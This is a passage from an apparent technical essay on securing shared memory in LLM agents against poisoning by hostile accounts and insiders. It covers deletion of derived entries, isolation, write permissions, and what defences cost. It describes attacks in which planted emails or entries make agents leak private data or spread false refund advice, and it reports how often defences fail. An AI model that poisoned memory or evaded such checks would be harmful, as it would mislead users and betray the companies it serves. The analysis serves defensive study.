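Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT's confirmation step on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which a planted email later makes an agent send private data to the attacker. Attacks on undefended agents succeeded up to 80% of the time, depending on the model and the type of memory. None succeeded when a language model checked each request for confirmation.

In both sets of tests, the hostile text came from outside, so applying the same barrier to colleagues' entries is an inference. The inference is fairly safe because the barrier depends on an entry's source, not on how honest its author seems.

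Finally, when the company discovers a hostile account, it would remove the account's entries and everything the agent derived from them, because the agent's summaries can preserve information from deleted entries. Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, gave an agent a secret, deleted the original record and then asked for the secret. A small model recovered it from a leftover summary in about two thirds of cases, but never after the researchers had also removed or rebuilt every summary based on that record.

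In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested six existing memory systems and found that 70% to 94% of the affected material remained available after its source became invalid. Withdrawing everything derived from the source reduced this to zero. Both results depend on a complete record of what came from what. *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that summaries that discard detail have already destroyed that record.

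### How much honest knowledge removal destroys

Removal can take a lot of good material with it. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, count every message the model saw while writing an entry as a source of that entry. If a share *p* of all messages has to go, an entry with *f* source messages survives with a probability of about

(1 − p)^f.

Suppose the attacker's 20 accounts wrote 1% of all messages. When those messages are removed, an entry based on four messages survives 96% of the time, but one based on 130 survives only 27% of the time. Ameur and colleagues measured similar losses. Removing 1% of messages erased 3.8% of derived entries when the agent worked from four messages at a time, and 73% when it summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries. A company that wants to remove an attacker's work should therefore have its agent write entries from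 small amounts of text, which also gave better answers in these tests.

The agent can use the remaining material to rebuild some of what it loses. Zhao and colleagues' method restored 22% of the items it tried to repair after deletions on one benchmark and 5% on another.

*Stashbird* (2026) uses a gentler rule that keeps a fact if another conversation still supports it. This would save many entries from honest users, but if the company had found only 12 of the attacker's 20 accounts, the other eight could keep the lie in place.

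### The three attackers against the combined design

The slow growth of weight stops the 20 fresh accounts. It also stops the aged accounts if they built their records on trivial questions, because each would have only about 1% of full influence on refunds. This works only if somebody marked refunds as costly before the attack.

The insider has earned full influence on refunds by doing the job well, so only the confirmation rule, which doesn't use contributor weights, protects the company's money. The rule doesn't cover colleagues, who may act on the agent's false advice without using the agent.

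The design leaves out MemShield because it would raise about 96 false alarms per 1,000 questions and miss an insider who posts once.

### Separate memories and access rules

The company could avoid much of this trouble by giving each user a separate memory, because a lie would then reach only the attacker's accounts.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) gives similar advice. Its *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* advises companies to divide agent memory by session, user, customer organisation, agent or group, and to grant access across those boundaries explicitly. It allows deliberately designed and authorised shared stores, such as a product guide for all support agents. It also recommends signatures on sensitive entries and alarms when one agent writes unusually often.

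Other designs share selectively. Collaborative Memory (Rezazadeh and colleagues, 2025) has private and shared stores and represents permissions as a graph linking users to agents, according to *AIM* (2026). *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (Lum and Zhang, 2026) keeps each agent's memories private unless the agent marks them as shared. In 450 trials with everything set to private, no agent saw another's memories. The paper's sharing rule controls who can read an entry but does not check whether a shared entry is true.

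Limiting who can write is more useful against this attacker. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) describes a system in which viewers can query a shared workspace but can't change it. If only the six people in finance could write about refunds, an attacker who took 20 of the 2,000 accounts at random would have only about a 6% chance of getting one of theirs. But an attacker who could choose accounts would target finance, and a dishonest finance specialist would already have permission. The rule would also stop a salesperson from recording that a refund procedure had changed.

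*GateMem* (2026) tested shared-memory agents at 2,218 checkpoints and found a consistent tension between answering usefully, enforcing access rules and honouring deletion requests. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) adds that a deployed shared memory would need users' consent and a way for them to inspect and delete what the agent has learned from them.

### What sharing is worth

Whether separation is worthwhile depends on how much users gain from one another. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Learning from Others, Acting for You* by comparing ShareMem, a system that shares procedures between users but keeps each user's preferences private, with a version in which each user's agent learned only from that user's history.

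On Mind2Web, a test of website use, an agent running on Qwen 3.6-27B completed 36.9% of steps correctly with no long-term memory, 43.1% with the user's own experience and 47.2% with both the user's own and shared experience. Across four models, sharing added 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points. It added 1.3 to 2.5 points on a test of personal assistance and 0.2 to 2.9 on a coding test.

The gain depended heavily on what the user's agent already knew. Hu and colleagues varied how they divided the training tasks among users, so that the user's own history covered more or fewer of the test websites.

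| Test tasks on websites the user's own history covered | Gain from sharing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.10 points |
| 50% | 1.30 points |
| 99% | −0.13 points |

Sharing therefore helps most on subjects where users have no relevant experience. On those subjects, users are also least able to recognise a lie, and an attacker's entry is likely to face the least competition.

Poor contributions reduced the benefit even without an attacker. When Hu and colleagues replaced human demonstrations with the agents' own, less reliable attempts, the success rate fell by 5.9 points with sharing and by 1.5 points without it. The drop was larger with sharing partly because the shared experience usually came from the same website as the task, so its quality mattered more.

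These results suggest that a company would lose only a few points of task success by separating its users' memories, and almost nothing where people repeat the same work. But the tests involved websites, personal assistance and code, and a company's own procedures might be harder to learn without colleagues' memories. The tests also didn't include an attacker, so they don't measure how much of the benefit of sharing would remain once a company added defences.

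A reasonable compromise would be to share routine procedures widely and restrict who can write about payments. ShareMem's separation of procedures from preferences would also help prevent honest mistakes, such as applying one analyst's definition of "last year" to everyone. When Hu and colleagues also let agents see other users' preferences, every model performed worse on average than with ShareMem on both tests that involved preferences.

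### What defences cost when nobody attacks

Most questions to a company's agent are unrelated to attacks, but every question passes through the defences. Bhowmik measured the side effects of four simple defences on ordinary conversations.

| Defence | Extra tokens | What it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for suspicious phrases | 0% | Nothing |
| Check on each message's source | 0% | Nothing |
| Model that screens each new message | 1.5% | 0.4% of messages |
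| Model that checks each retrieved memory | 3.0% | 2.2% of retrieved memories |

Using all four defences together added 4.5% to the number of tokens, the units of text that models process and providers charge for. None of the defences measurably reduced accuracy, but the study was too small to reliably detect a loss of one or two points. The test data also treated every message as coming from the user, so the source check had no messages from other sources to act on.

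Accuracy doesn't measure all of the harm. Of the 50 audited decisions by the model that checked retrieved memories, 26 had removed a memory relevant to the question, and three of those had turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The model was given neither the question nor the conversation the memory came from, and each memory it rejected was rejected 2.4 times on average. A contributor whose memory looked odd out of context could therefore have it rejected repeatedly without finding out.

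Lightweight filters may also provide little protection. *MemForm* (2026) tested five defences against attacks on how an agent forms its memories. The best, A-MemGuard, reduced the average attack success rate by only 8.2 percentage points. Most of that reduction came from one type of attack, whose success rate fell from 57% to 21%. The success rate of another type rose slightly.

Stronger defences have bigger drawbacks. SMSR needs ten model calls per question. On the four main models, PerMIT's confirmation step rejected 9% to 14% of harmless requests when the agent's own model did the checking, and 8% to 32% when two smaller models were used as checkers. Jiang and colleagues didn't measure how much time human reviewers would need.

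These drawbacks affect new employees more than patient attackers. Under the combined design, a new employee who corrected a refund entry would start with about 0.005% of full influence, because the low starting weight and the hundredfold reduction for refunds multiply. The new employee may already have the right answer, while an attacker who plans months ahead can wait to gain influence.

People with rare knowledge lose out even after many years. Suppose one in every 1,000 single-author entries is a lie, and each true one saves the company $20. A rule that blocks all such entries gives up $19,980 in savings for each lie it stops. This could be worthwhile for refunds, where one lie might cost far more, but not for advice about printers.

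For costly subjects, the company could let the finance department approve a specialist's entry directly, so the specialist wouldn't need endorsements from colleagues who can't judge it. That would keep rare knowledge available, but finance staff would spend time checking entries, and an attacker would have a strong reason to hijack their accounts.
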